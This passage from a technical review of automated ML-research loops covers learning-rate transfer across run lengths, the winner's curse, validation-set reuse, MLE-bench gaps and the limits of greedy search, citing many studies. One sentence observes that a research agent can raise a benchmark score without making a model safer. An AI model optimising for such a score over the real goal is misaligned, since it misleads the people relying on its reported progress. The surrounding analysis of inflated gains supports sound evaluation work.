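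In language models it does fall. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, trained models for different numbers of steps at the same batch size, with a complete cosine schedule each time. When training was $\kappa$ times as long, the best learning rate was lower by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{\kappa}$. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a slower decline. It varied the training of a 208-million-parameter model from 10.4 billion to 166.4 billion tokens and fitted

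$$\eta^* = 24.27 \cdot T^{-0.320},$$

where $\eta^*$ is the best rate and $T$ the number of tokens. Over that sixteenfold range, the formula lowers the rate from about 0.015 to 0.006. When the researchers left out one token budget at a time and predicted its best rate from the others, the average error was 1.5%.

The evidence from *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* is weaker. The learning rate chosen at the long budget was half the rate chosen at the short budget, but the tracing window also changed, so longer training may not explain the whole difference. The study also tested keeping the short-budget window for the long run, but it retuned the learning rate for that test, so it cannot show how much keeping the short-run rate would have hurt performance.

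The shape of the best schedule also changes with run length. Mlodozeniec and colleagues divided a run into 16 intervals of 77 million tokens and let the learning rate stay the same or drop to a lower one of five possible values at the end of each. They tested 4,842 of these schedules and picked the best one for each of five run lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer run.

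### A scaling rule and its limits

Mlodozeniec and colleagues turn their observation into a rule. If the amount of training data grows by a factor $m_D$ and the batch size by a factor $m_B$, the learning rate changes by

$$\eta_{\text{long}} = \eta_{\text{short}}\,\sqrt{\frac{m_B}{m_D}}.$$

At a fixed batch size, the rule divides the learning rate by the square root of the increase in training length. If the batch grows in proportion to the data, the number of updates stays the same and so does the learning rate. The rule scales weight decay by the same factor as the learning rate and adjusts the other settings of AdamW, the optimizer used in the study. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients, which should cover proportionally more steps in a longer run.

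The square root follows from a simplified model in which each update is a small movement in a useful direction plus a random movement, both proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. After $S$ updates, the total useful movement is proportional to $\eta S$, while the random movements partly cancel and their total grows only as $\eta\sqrt{S}$. Quadrupling $S$ and halving $\eta$ therefore leaves the total random movement unchanged and doubles the useful movement. Mlodozeniec and colleagues check the idea by adding data only through larger batches, with the number of updates fixed. The best learning rate then stays almost the same, as the rule predicts.

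Other researchers agree that the best learning rate falls as training data increases, but they dispute how fast. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) calls this fall robust at fixed batch size but notes that no well-tested theory predicts its speed. The paper finds that dividing the rate by the square root of the increase in data lowers it too much, and it divides by the cube root instead. That exponent of 1/3 is close to the 0.32 in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling*. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that earlier experiments by Bjorck and colleagues gave exponents from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on model size.

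The choice of exponent makes a large difference for a program tuned in five-minute runs. The table shows how much each exponent would lower the peak learning rate if the model, batch size and hardware stayed the same.

| Length of target run | Exponent 0.32 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | divide by 1.6 | divide by 2.0 | divide by 2.6 |
| 2 hours | divide by 2.8 | divide by 4.9 | divide by 9.3 |
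| 12 hours | divide by 4.9 | divide by 12 | divide by 32 |

Small errors in the learning rate raise the loss only slightly. Near the best rate, the loss is approximately a parabola in $\log \eta$, so the excess loss grows with the square of the error in $\log \eta$. If the true exponent is 0.5, leaving the rate unchanged adds about $(0.5/0.32)^2 \approx 2.4$ times as much loss as it would if the exponent were 0.32 and the parabola equally steep. The approximation fails at very high rates, where training can become unstable and the loss can rise abruptly.

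Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect their rule to fail at large batch sizes, because the argument behind it assumes small steps. They also warn that it may apply only to the cosine schedule. If the shape of the schedule changes with run length, the best peak rate may follow a different rule. They tested their rule on only one type of model and one dataset. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) applies the 0.32 exponent to several optimizers, with budgets from 1 to 24 training tokens per parameter, but says it has not established this as the best rule for all of them. It uses the exponent as a convention, and that use is not further evidence for the rule.

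The largest application comes from the Korean company Kakao. In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed a learning rate for training a 155-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. They trained a smaller model at several learning rates for about 500 billion tokens, estimated the best rate at regular points during training, and extrapolated the trend to 20 times as many tokens. This gave a learning rate of $3.85\times10^{-4}$.

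These runs were unfinished, which should have favoured low learning rates. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by averaging the weights from recent checkpoints before measuring the loss. Averaging cancels much of the noise, much as learning-rate decay does.

The trend line fitted the estimates well, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but the roughly 25 points all came from the same five training runs, so they are not 25 independent tests. The large model trained without sudden jumps in loss and did well on benchmarks, which shows that the learning rate was usable. Kim and colleagues could not afford the further full-scale runs needed to show whether it was the best.

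### Which case applies to autoresearch

Each autoresearch run is short but completes its learning-rate schedule. According to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), the program sets the learning rate based on the fraction of the 300-second training budget that has elapsed. The default schedule lowers the rate to zero over the second half of the run. A change that slows down each step therefore reduces the number of steps, but the rate still reaches zero by the end. Because of this, the loop should tend to choose peak learning rates that are too high for long training, the opposite of the error that Wu and colleagues found.

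The changes that agents have kept fit this expectation only loosely. DeepBlueDynamics' fork of karpathy/autoresearch lists settings from 215 experiments on an H100 GPU. The learning rate of the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, rose from 0.6 to 0.9, and this improved validation loss by 0.005 BPB. The batch size was halved, which by itself would call for a lower learning rate under the square-root rule. But the list contains no long runs, so 0.9 might also be better than 0.6 over several hours.

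In Chavarro Polania's tests, the benefit of a higher learning rate for the main weights shrank by more than 90% between two-minute and ten-minute runs. Such a rapid decline would be expected if the best learning rate falls as runs get longer, but it does not prove that the higher rate would eventually perform worse.

The program defines its learning-rate schedule in fractions of the time budget, so the schedule stretches correctly when someone raises the budget from five minutes to two hours. The peak rate does not change, and the scaling rules suggest lowering it before judging whether the agent's other changes transfer, since a rate that is too high could make a good architecture look bad. An agent may also rewrite the schedule to depend on a fixed number of steps. The decay can then end long before a longer run does, as happened when Chen and colleagues retrained programs from *Auto-Research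 Arena*.

A short warmup can work against the general tendency of short runs to favor learning rates that are too high. A high peak rate can look bad because the run gives the model too little time to adjust to it, and *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* finds that a longer warmup can make such a rate competitive. At some peak rates, the best warmup length also grows with run length. If an agent keeps warmup short to fit a five-minute run, it may reject high rates that would have worked in a long run. The strength of this effect depends on the schedule the agent starts from.

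Five-minute runs are also shorter than the runs on which most of these rules rest. On an A100, a five-minute autoresearch run processes about 200 million tokens, or about four for each of the starting program's 50 million parameters. That is a fifth of the Chinchilla budget, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026), the full paper behind the Kempner Institute's summary, tested how early in training researchers can choose settings for two schedules that don't require a planned end date. In these schedules, the rate stays constant or falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the final model is an average of recent weights. The chosen settings first transferred consistently for both schedules and both model sizes at four times the Chinchilla budget, although those chosen at one times the budget came close.

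Other loops can fall under the first case. Some save computing time by starting long runs and stopping those that look weak after a few minutes, while the learning rate is still high. Because such a loop compares unfinished runs, it will tend to discard high rates whose benefits would appear only after the decay. If it then tunes the survivors in complete short runs, it can make both errors, because the early stopping removes rates that are high enough for a long run and the later tuning favours rates that are too high for one. These errors need not cancel, since the first depends on how far the learning rate has fallen when the loop stops runs, and the second depends on how much longer the target run is.

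## Noise, repeated selection and overfitting to the score

A loop with well-chosen run lengths and learning rates would still keep some changes that have no effect, because they got lucky scores. These changes don't help in the target run either, and a researcher may wrongly blame the lack of improvement on the short search runs.

### How a log of successes can grow by chance

Suppose an agent tries 700 changes, none of which has any effect. The scores then differ only because of seed noise. The loop compares each new score with the best one on record, which it does not measure again.

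After trial $k$ the log holds $k+1$ scores, counting the baseline. Each is equally likely to be the best, so trial $k$ sets a record with probability $1/(k+1)$. The expected number of kept changes is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{701} \approx 6.1.$$

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of the 700 scores will be about 3.1 standard deviations better than the program's true average. With an illustrative standard deviation of 0.001 BPB, the log would contain six successes and a total gain of about 0.003 BPB, all due to luck. This false gain is proportional to the noise but grows slowly with the number of trials, from about 2.5 standard deviations after 100 trials to 3.9 after 10,000.

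The timing of the false successes also makes them look real. On average, half occur within the first 31 trials, and the rest become steadily rarer. Real improvements often follow the same pattern because people find the easy ones first.

Real gains make room for more false ones. After a large improvement, the new incumbent's score comes from a single run that was probably no luckier than average, so a useless change can again easily beat it by chance. Three large gains spread evenly over 700 trials would leave four stretches of about 174 useless changes each. The loop would keep about 4.7 useless changes per stretch, so about 19 of the 22 successes in the log would be useless.

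Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, but that count alone doesn't show how many were real. The 11% faster training of a larger model is better evidence that some were, because changes kept only through luck would be unlikely to produce it. The example probably exaggerates the problem, because many edits do serious harm and a loop rarely keeps those by accident.

Noise also favours changes that make results less predictable. Once the record is three standard deviations better than average, a change with no effect has a 0.13% chance of beating it, while a change that doubles the standard deviation without improving the average has a 6.7% chance. A loop can therefore drift towards less stable training.

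### Seed noise, a reused validation set and the wrong score

Three separate problems can make a logged gain larger than the gain in the target run. As before, $g_S$ and $g_T$ are a change's true reductions in BPB in search runs and in the target run. Let $\hat g$ be the gain in the log, and $g_V$ the average gain over many seeds on the loop's own validation text instead of fresh text. Then

$$\hat g - g_T = \underbrace{(\hat g - g_V)}_{\text{seed noise}} + \underbrace{(g_V - g_S)}_{\text{luck with the validation text}} + \underbrace{(g_S - g_T)}_{\text{wrong score}}.$$

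Repeating a run with new seeds shows how much the score varies with the seed. For example, Chavarro Polania's schedule setting seemed harmful in single two-minute runs but had no detectable effect in repeated runs of five and ten minutes. Scoring a change on fresh text from the same source shows how much of its gain is specific to the validation text. Scores on the two texts differ even when a loop uses the validation text only once, but repeated selection biases the difference in favor of the validation text, because the loop keeps programs that happen to suit it.

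Neither check helps if the score measures the wrong thing. A score taken after five minutes of training is the wrong measure if the goal is a model that is good after two hours. BPB may also be the wrong measure if the goal is a model that answers questions well, and an agent doing alignment research can raise a benchmark score without making a model safer.

In a hypothetical example, the log shows a gain of 0.006 BPB. The gain falls to 0.003 with ten new seeds and to 0.002 on fresh text, and in a two-hour run the change makes BPB worse by 0.001. Of the total drop of 0.007, seed noise accounts for 0.003, the validation text for 0.001, and the difference between the search run and the target run for 0.003.

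### A model of the winner's curse

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang measured this kind of inflation in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions and no model is trained. The model works on a task, sees some of its mistakes, and writes up to four new versions of the instructions. The loop scores each version on a small selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instructions.

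In their selection model, the true effects of the candidates in one round vary with standard deviation $s$, and each measured effect contains its own error with standard deviation $e$. All candidates also share the incumbent's measurement error, but on a fresh selection set this averages out to zero. The candidate with the best measured score then overstates its true gain by an average of

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K,$$

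where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal numbers, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. The overstatement is large when the noise is large compared with the real differences between candidates, and it grows with the number of candidates.

Suppose $s$ and $e$ are both 7 percentage points and the loop tests four candidates on 16 questions. The winner's measured gain then exceeds its true gain by 5.1 points on average. With 256 questions, $e$ falls to a quarter of its size and the average overstatement falls to 0.4 points, because small errors rarely change which candidate wins.

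Autoresearch tests one change at a time. For a single candidate, $\kappa_1$ is zero, so its score is correct on average, and all the bias comes from keeping only the changes that appear to help. Hu and Tang calculate that a change that makes the program worse by one standard deviation of the noise still passes the test 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured gain averages about half a standard deviation.

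Harmful proposals were common in the experiments. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC, where the model sorts questions into 50 types. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites beat the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task. When candidates were scored on 16 questions, the winner's true advantage over the average candidate in its round was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage.

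Hu and Tang also checked the model against changes that loops kept in their first round, before any reuse of the selection set. With 16 questions, the measured gains from these changes were too high by 9.1 points on average, and the model's estimate was 9.0. The agreement was much worse for individual tasks. On Banking77, a set of customer messages to a bank, the gains were too high by 12.9 points, and the model's estimate was 7.0.

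### What the loops reported and what they gained

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the first run of the main study. They tested four combinations of model and task, with eight seeds each, and scored the final instructions on 600 held-out questions. Each loop reused one selection set for 20 rounds. The final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

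On Banking77, with 16 selection questions, the loops logged an average gain of 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. On TREC, held-out accuracy did improve, and it improved more with a larger selection set. The smaller model gained 13.7 held-out points with 16 questions and 24.2 with 256. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the larger selection set made the reports more accurate but did not detectably improve the result.

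Score inflation matters more when little real improvement remains. Hu and Tang used a newer model and restarted loops from instructions that were already competent. In the first four runs on each task, the average reported gain for loops with 16 questions was 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. A mature training program is in a similar position, since its developers have already made the large gains.

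GEPA, a more complex program that evolves instructions and returns the version with the best validation score, also produced inflated scores. When Hu and Tang started it from its own best program with 16 validation questions, the reported gains were 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. The inflated gains are in the scores GEPA uses for selection, whereas its developers report their published results on separate test sets.

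A small audit scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain in these loops, so 64 questions are too few to tell whether a given loop has made progress.

### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

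If lucky changes get in because the standard is too low, an obvious remedy is to raise it. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules:

- a significance test at the 5% level;
- a threshold calibrated on earlier pilot runs, which takes into account how often proposals are harmful;
- a rule that picks the best candidate on half the questions and keeps it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.

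None of the alternatives did better than greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and the two-half rule 1.6 points below, averaged over 32 pairs of runs. Neither difference was statistically significant. For the calibrated threshold, the study could reliably detect only an improvement of about 3.2 points or more, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

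The significance test is the clearest example of how a cautious rule can make better individual decisions and still produce a worse program if it leaves too much untried. In eight runs on TREC, greedy loops with the smaller model kept 22 changes, four of them harmful. Loops with the significance test kept two, neither harmful. But the greedy loops gained 13.7 points and those with the test gained 6.3, because the test also rejected large real improvements.

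Greedy loops may also become stricter by themselves, because a lucky incumbent has an inflated score that every later candidate has to beat. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. In their runs with 16 questions, the measured gains from later changes were too high by 5.2 points, while the model for fresh questions predicted 9.7. The smaller overstatement is consistent with lock-in, but the experiments did not isolate the cause. In one setting, Hu and Tang drew new questions every round so that the incumbent could not carry its old luck forward, and the final gain was no higher.

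Lock-in should be stronger for seed noise, because a changed training program needs a new run with its own luck, whereas revised instructions may share the incumbent's luck with particular questions. If the recorded best score is three standard deviations too good, a real improvement of one standard deviation has only a 2.3% chance of beating it. Rerunning the incumbent for every comparison would remove this barrier, but a useless change would then win half the time. In the example of 700 useless changes, the loop would keep about 350 instead of six.

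The formula for the winner's curse also applies to training if $e$ includes seed noise, since it depends only on the sizes of the errors and the real effects. The measured figures do not apply, because the instruction loops used right-or-wrong answers, with as few as 16 questions, and most of their noise came from the choice of questions. A language model's validation loss averages over far more predictions, so the choice of text should matter less and seed noise more. Hu and Tang did not test loops that edit code, but they expect random variation between runs to make the winner's curse larger when the real effects stay the same.

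### Reusing one validation set

Statisticians and computer scientists studied the reuse of test data long before agents ran experiments. The standard guarantee applies to classifiers chosen without looking at their test scores. For $k$ such classifiers and $n$ test examples, the probability that at least one measured accuracy is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. With 700 classifiers and 10,000 examples, all the scores are within 2.3 percentage points of the true accuracies with at least 95% probability. With 16 examples, the margin grows to 57 points, which is too wide to be useful.

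This guarantee no longer applies once earlier scores influence what people try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this on synthetic data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random attributes for each example and labelled every example at random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. An analyst selected attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the held-out data, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out data, because each attribute matched the labels there slightly by chance and combining them added up these small effects.

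Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the held-out data. It compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst receives the held-out result with random noise added. Dwork and colleagues prove that the analyst can then use the held-out data to answer a very large number of questions, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often.

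*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle scores submissions on one part of the test data during a contest and ranks the teams on another part at the end. Under the Ladder rule, a team sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the team sees its previous best again.

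To test the rule, Blum and Hardt simulated an attack. The attacker submits random answers, keeps the submissions that happen to score better than a coin toss, and takes a majority vote among them. With ordinary scoring, the vote appears more accurate as the number of submissions $k$ grows, and the error in its score is of the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. Under the Ladder rule, only about $\log k$ submissions set a new record, for the same reason that only six of 700 useless changes do. The error in this attack then grows to about $\sqrt{\log k/n}$.

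Blum and Hardt suggest that this may explain why reuse often does little harm in practice. Someone who checks only whether a new program is clearly better than the best one so far is already roughly following the Ladder rule. A keep-or-discard loop is similar, but it usually has no margin, and the agent also sees the scores of discarded programs. The theory therefore offers some reassurance about autoresearch but no guarantee. It also does not cover seed noise, because it deals with finished classifiers whose answers do not change.

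Researchers at first disagreed about how much overfitting comes from reusing held-out data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the rankings during and after more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

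Image recognition was an even harder test, because thousands of researchers had used the same images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy on the new sets fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

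The pattern of these drops suggests that overfitting was not the main cause. If reusing the old test images had caused them, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, since researchers had tuned them on those images for longest. Instead, the newest models lost the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. The order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. The old score had therefore measured something a little different from what people wanted to know, and ten years of selection had added little further error.

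*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers one reason why reuse has little effect. Many models make similar mistakes, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer chances for a lucky score than testing a thousand unrelated ones. An agent's successive edits to one program should also produce similar models. Reuse can still do harm, though. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines cases in which further tuning improves the validation score but selects worse settings. This happened in about 40% of tuning runs, and testing repeatedly on different splits of the data reduced the problem.

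These findings are compatible with the large gaps in the instruction loops. ImageNet researchers had tens of thousands of images and compared models that often differed by several points, whereas Hu and Tang found the largest gaps with 16 questions. Kaggle also limits how often a team can submit, while an agent working overnight usually does not have a limit.

### The gap between validation and test scores on MLE-bench

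Agents that do machine learning have shown a much larger gap than the human contestants. MLE-bench tests agents on past Kaggle competitions and records how often they would have won a medal. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran several agents on 22 of these competitions, with 24 hours and one GPU per attempt. Each agent tried many solutions and submitted the one with the best validation score. For a greedy agent, validation scores kept improving throughout the 24 hours, while the actual medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

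Toledo and colleagues then tested how much access to the test scores would help the agents. When the agents searched as usual but submitted the solution with the best test score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. When test scores also guided the search, the total improvement was 9.4 points for an agent that used tree search, 12.4 for one that used an evolutionary method, and 15 and 16.6 for two greedy agents. Selecting the final solution by test score accounted for all of this improvement for the tree-search and evolutionary agents. It accounted for more than 60% for the greedy agents, so misleading scores seem to have harmed their search as well.

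These figures overstate what better validation could achieve. Picking the best of many test scores is subject to the winner's curse, because some of the chosen solutions will have been lucky on the test data. Even an agent with a completely unbiased validation score could not match that result. The gain of about 10 points from submitting the top three solutions and counting the best is overstated for the same reason.

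Toledo and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting, but several of them later disputed that explanation in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). That paper points out that in the earlier setup each agent split the data and calculated its validation score itself, and could do so differently for every solution. One solution could score higher than another because its split was easier. In some cases a bug in the agent's scoring code produced a perfect score, which no later solution could beat.

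Their new agent, AIRA2, uses a procedure called *Hidden Consistent Evaluation*. Before the search begins, the system divides the labelled data once: 80% for training, 10% for scoring solutions during the search, and 10% for choosing the final one. Every solution uses the same split. A separate program scores the solutions, and the agent sees the score but never the answers.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this on 30 competitions and measured the agent's *percentile rank*, its position among the human contestants, where 100 is the top. Without the procedure, the average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With it, the average was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. The differences are 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the researchers' own analysis gives smaller benefits of 13.0 and 18.4. The procedure improved the rank even though it withheld a fifth of the data from training.

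This comparison does not settle whether overfitting had been the problem, because the procedure changed several things at once. In a narrower comparison, Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose the final solution using either the 10% of the data that had guided the search or another 10% that the search had never used. If the agent had overfitted to the search data, the unused data should have led to clearly better choices. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising with either method. Most of the earlier decline therefore seems to have come from inconsistent scoring rather than repeated use of the same examples. They caution that overfitting could still appear when agents have more computing power.

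Using the same validation split for every solution makes comparisons fairer, because easy validation examples improve every solution's score by a similar amount. If each solution has its own split, differences between splits add noise to the comparison, just as differences between seeds do, and the search favors solutions whose validation examples happened to be easy.

Autoresearch already has much of this protection because every program is scored on the same validation text with the same code, so an improvement as large as AIRA2's is unlikely. But it has no second set for choosing the final program, and it usually tests each change with a single run. Reusing large test sets did little harm, so running the winning program with a few extra seeds would probably correct more of the error in its reported gain than a new validation set would.

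## What greedy keep-or-discard search adds

A keep-or-discard loop can miss the best program within its reach even when scores are exact and search runs are as long as the target run. This greedy search keeps only changes that immediately improve the score, so it gets stuck at a *local optimum*, a program that no single change improves, even if a quite different program would score much better.

### Two changes that help only together

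In this invented example, an agent can raise the peak learning rate or lengthen the warmup. A high rate makes training unstable unless the warmup is long, and a long warmup wastes time when the rate is low. The scores are in bits per byte and contain no noise.

| | Short warmup | Long warmup |
|---|---|---|
| Low peak rate | 1.100 | 1.104 |
| High peak rate | 1.106 | 1.092 |

The program starts with the low rate and the short warmup. The loop tries the high rate alone, which is 0.006 worse, then the long warmup alone, which is 0.004 worse, and discards both. Making both changes together would improve the score by 0.008, but a loop that makes one change at a time can reach that pair only through a program it has discarded. If the two effects added up, the pair would score 1.110. The difference between that figure and the actual score of 1.092 is the *interaction* of the two settings.

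The time needed to test combinations of changes grows quickly. With five-minute runs, testing all 190 pairs of twenty possible changes takes 16 hours, and testing all 1,140 sets of three takes four days.

An agent can avoid the trap by making both changes in one edit, which Karpathy's rules allow. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) gives an example from fine-tuning a small language model to classify sentiment. In the second round, the agent raised a setting that multiplies the effective learning rate, and at the same time strengthened dropout and weight decay to compensate. All three runs found this combination, which added 0.3 to 0.5 points of validation accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether the changes would have failed separately, but an agent that knows which settings to change together doesn't have to find the combination by chance.

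Larger edits make it harder to learn which part helped, so they are not always better. *AutoAssumption* (2026) compares a search that changes one design assumption at a time with two that rewrite code more freely, on a task that involves compressing language models' stored context. After two new algorithms, the freer searches scored 76.1 and 75.4 points, and the one-change search scored 70.7. After ten, the freer searches scored 79.7 and 78.5, and the one-change search scored 79.3.

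A loop can also escape by sometimes accepting a worse score. In *simulated annealing*, it accepts a change that raises BPB by $d$ with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls during the search. With $T = 0.004$, the loop in the example would accept the long warmup 37% of the time, and the high rate would then improve the score by 0.012.

Annealing did not help in Li's tests. On a task of writing rules to diagnose breast cancer, greedy search reached an average test accuracy of 95.9% in about three rounds, while annealing reached 94.1% in about seven. Li attributes this to the language model proposing mostly conventional settings. If that narrow range contains only one local optimum, greedy search cannot get stuck at a worse one. These were small tasks with three runs per method, and Li does not rule out a benefit on harder ones. The explanation also implies that no acceptance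 rule can find the best program if it lies outside the range an agent will consider.

Some apparent local optima are due only to noise, since an unlucky score can make a good change look bad. White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, found far fewer local optima when they reduced the noise in benchmarks for neural-network design. With less noise, simple hill-climbing, a greedy search, beat many leading methods.

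### How one short-run choice shapes later ones

The loop tests each new change on a program that includes all the changes it has kept so far. The final program can therefore depend on the order of the experiments, which is known as *path dependence*. This means a choice that suits only short runs can affect later choices, as a second invented example shows.

| Program | Search run, BPB | Target run, BPB |
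|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, low rate (start) | 1.100 | 0.960 |
| Eight layers, high rate | 1.103 | 0.963 |
| Six layers, low rate | 1.095 | 0.968 |
| Six layers, high rate | 1.088 | 0.965 |

The loop first cuts the model to six layers and then raises the learning rate. In the target run, the smaller model worsens BPB by 0.008, and the higher rate recovers 0.003 of that. The higher rate helps only because the loop has already made the model too small, so a researcher who tests it only on the six-layer model will wrongly conclude that it transfers. If the researcher restores the eight layers and keeps the higher rate, the result is 0.963 BPB, still worse than the original program.

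The order in which the agent tries the two changes can determine the final program. If the agent had tried the high rate first, the loop would have discarded it. The rate would become useful after the cut to six layers, but a keep-or-discard loop has no rule for retesting discarded changes. Unless the agent thought to try the high rate again, the search would end at 1.095 instead of 1.088.

After 20 kept changes, the loop has thus tested the last one only in combination with the other 19.

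### Ten weeks with one agent

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed a single agent through about 100 experiments. Its task was to improve an image classifier whose attention layers were allowed to relate feature channels to each other but not positions in the image. Most published designs rely on attention between positions, so the agent could not simply copy one.

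The agent worked in a keep-or-discard loop, running one experiment at a time with one change in each. The project took ten weeks and about 2,400 GPU-hours. The median run lasted about two and a half hours, so the study is an example of greedy search without a five-minute limit.

The first 42 experiments used a model of about 5.8 million parameters and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Safdar and Saadeldin divide these experiments into three stages.

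| Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 percentage points |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 |

The first change, which added a feedforward layer to each attention block, raised accuracy by 21.4 points, about 80% of the agent's total gain on CIFAR-10. Some later gains were tiny, and the agent did not repeat runs with new seeds. It kept one change worth 0.01 points, which is one image in the usual 10,000-image test set, and discarded another of the same size.

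Gains also shrink when little improvement remains, so a long plateau doesn't prove that the search was stuck at a local optimum. In this case, further improvement was possible. After experiment 42, the team gave the agent access to research papers, allowed it to change the model's code and asked for bolder ideas. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, the agent kept 8 of the next 21 changes, and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. The keep-or-discard rule stayed the same throughout, so greedy acceptance alone cannot explain the plateau, and the agent had also been trying too narrow a range of changes.

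Safdar and Saadeldin report that after a bold idea failed, the agent went back to small changes for several experiments, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It also kept to small changes after a success in the last phase, which used the much larger ImageNet dataset. The agent found a form of attention that helped and used less compute, then tried five narrow variations, all of which failed. Its notes included the instruction to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation. When it finally tried a different operator, accuracy fell by 0.52 points.

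Eighteen experiments in that phase raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%, measured after 100 passes through the training data. The team trained the starting design for 300 passes but not the winning design, so nobody knows whether the 0.26-point gain would remain after longer training.

### Did the rule cause the caution?

Safdar and Saadeldin argue that the workflow caused most of the agent's preference for small steps. A rule that compares every change with one incumbent does not let the agent develop several designs side by side, return to an earlier one, or combine two ideas that failed separately. They attribute the retreat after bold changes failed, and the habit of relying on familiar papers, to the agent itself.

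The claim about what the keep-or-discard rule excludes is right, but the evidence that the rule made the agent cautious is weaker. One of the main observations is that the agent became much more adventurous when it got new tools and instructions, although the underlying model had not changed. This shows that the workflow mattered. But the keep-or-discard rule had not changed either, so the observation can't show that the rule was responsible for the earlier caution.

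The agent also ignored some suggestions that the rule permitted. For example, the research brief listed training the model to imitate a larger one, but the agent never proposed this on its own. Safdar and Saadeldin describe their division between workflow and agent as a hypothesis. Testing it would require running the same agent on the same problem under different rules.

### Three settings that reversed

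After the CIFAR-10 experiments, the agent moved to a 22-million-parameter model and to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Three training settings it had chosen on the small model turned out to be wrong for the larger one: mixup, which trains on blends of two images; label smoothing, which teaches the model to be slightly less certain of the correct label; and drop path, which randomly skips layers during training. All three make it harder for a model to memorise its training data.

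| Setting | CIFAR-10, 5.8M parameters | CIFAR-100, 22M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Turning it off gained 0.68 points | Turning it on gained 0.77 |
| Label smoothing | Turning it off gained 0.13 | Turning it on gained 0.30 |
| Drop path | Turning it off gained 0.46 | Turning it off lost 0.60 |

The results are less clear-cut than the table suggests. The agent turned off Mixup together with CutMix, a related method, so the 0.68 points can't be attributed to Mixup alone. A later test of light Mixup by itself lost 0.27 points on CIFAR-10, which supports the reversal. The agent had also begun to restore drop path before it left CIFAR-10. It added a mild form in the deepest layers for a gain of 0.04 points, then extended it for another 0.03. If those gains were real, changes to the rest of the program had already made the earlier decision wrong. The label-smoothing gain of 0.13 on CIFAR-10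 comes from single runs and could be chance.

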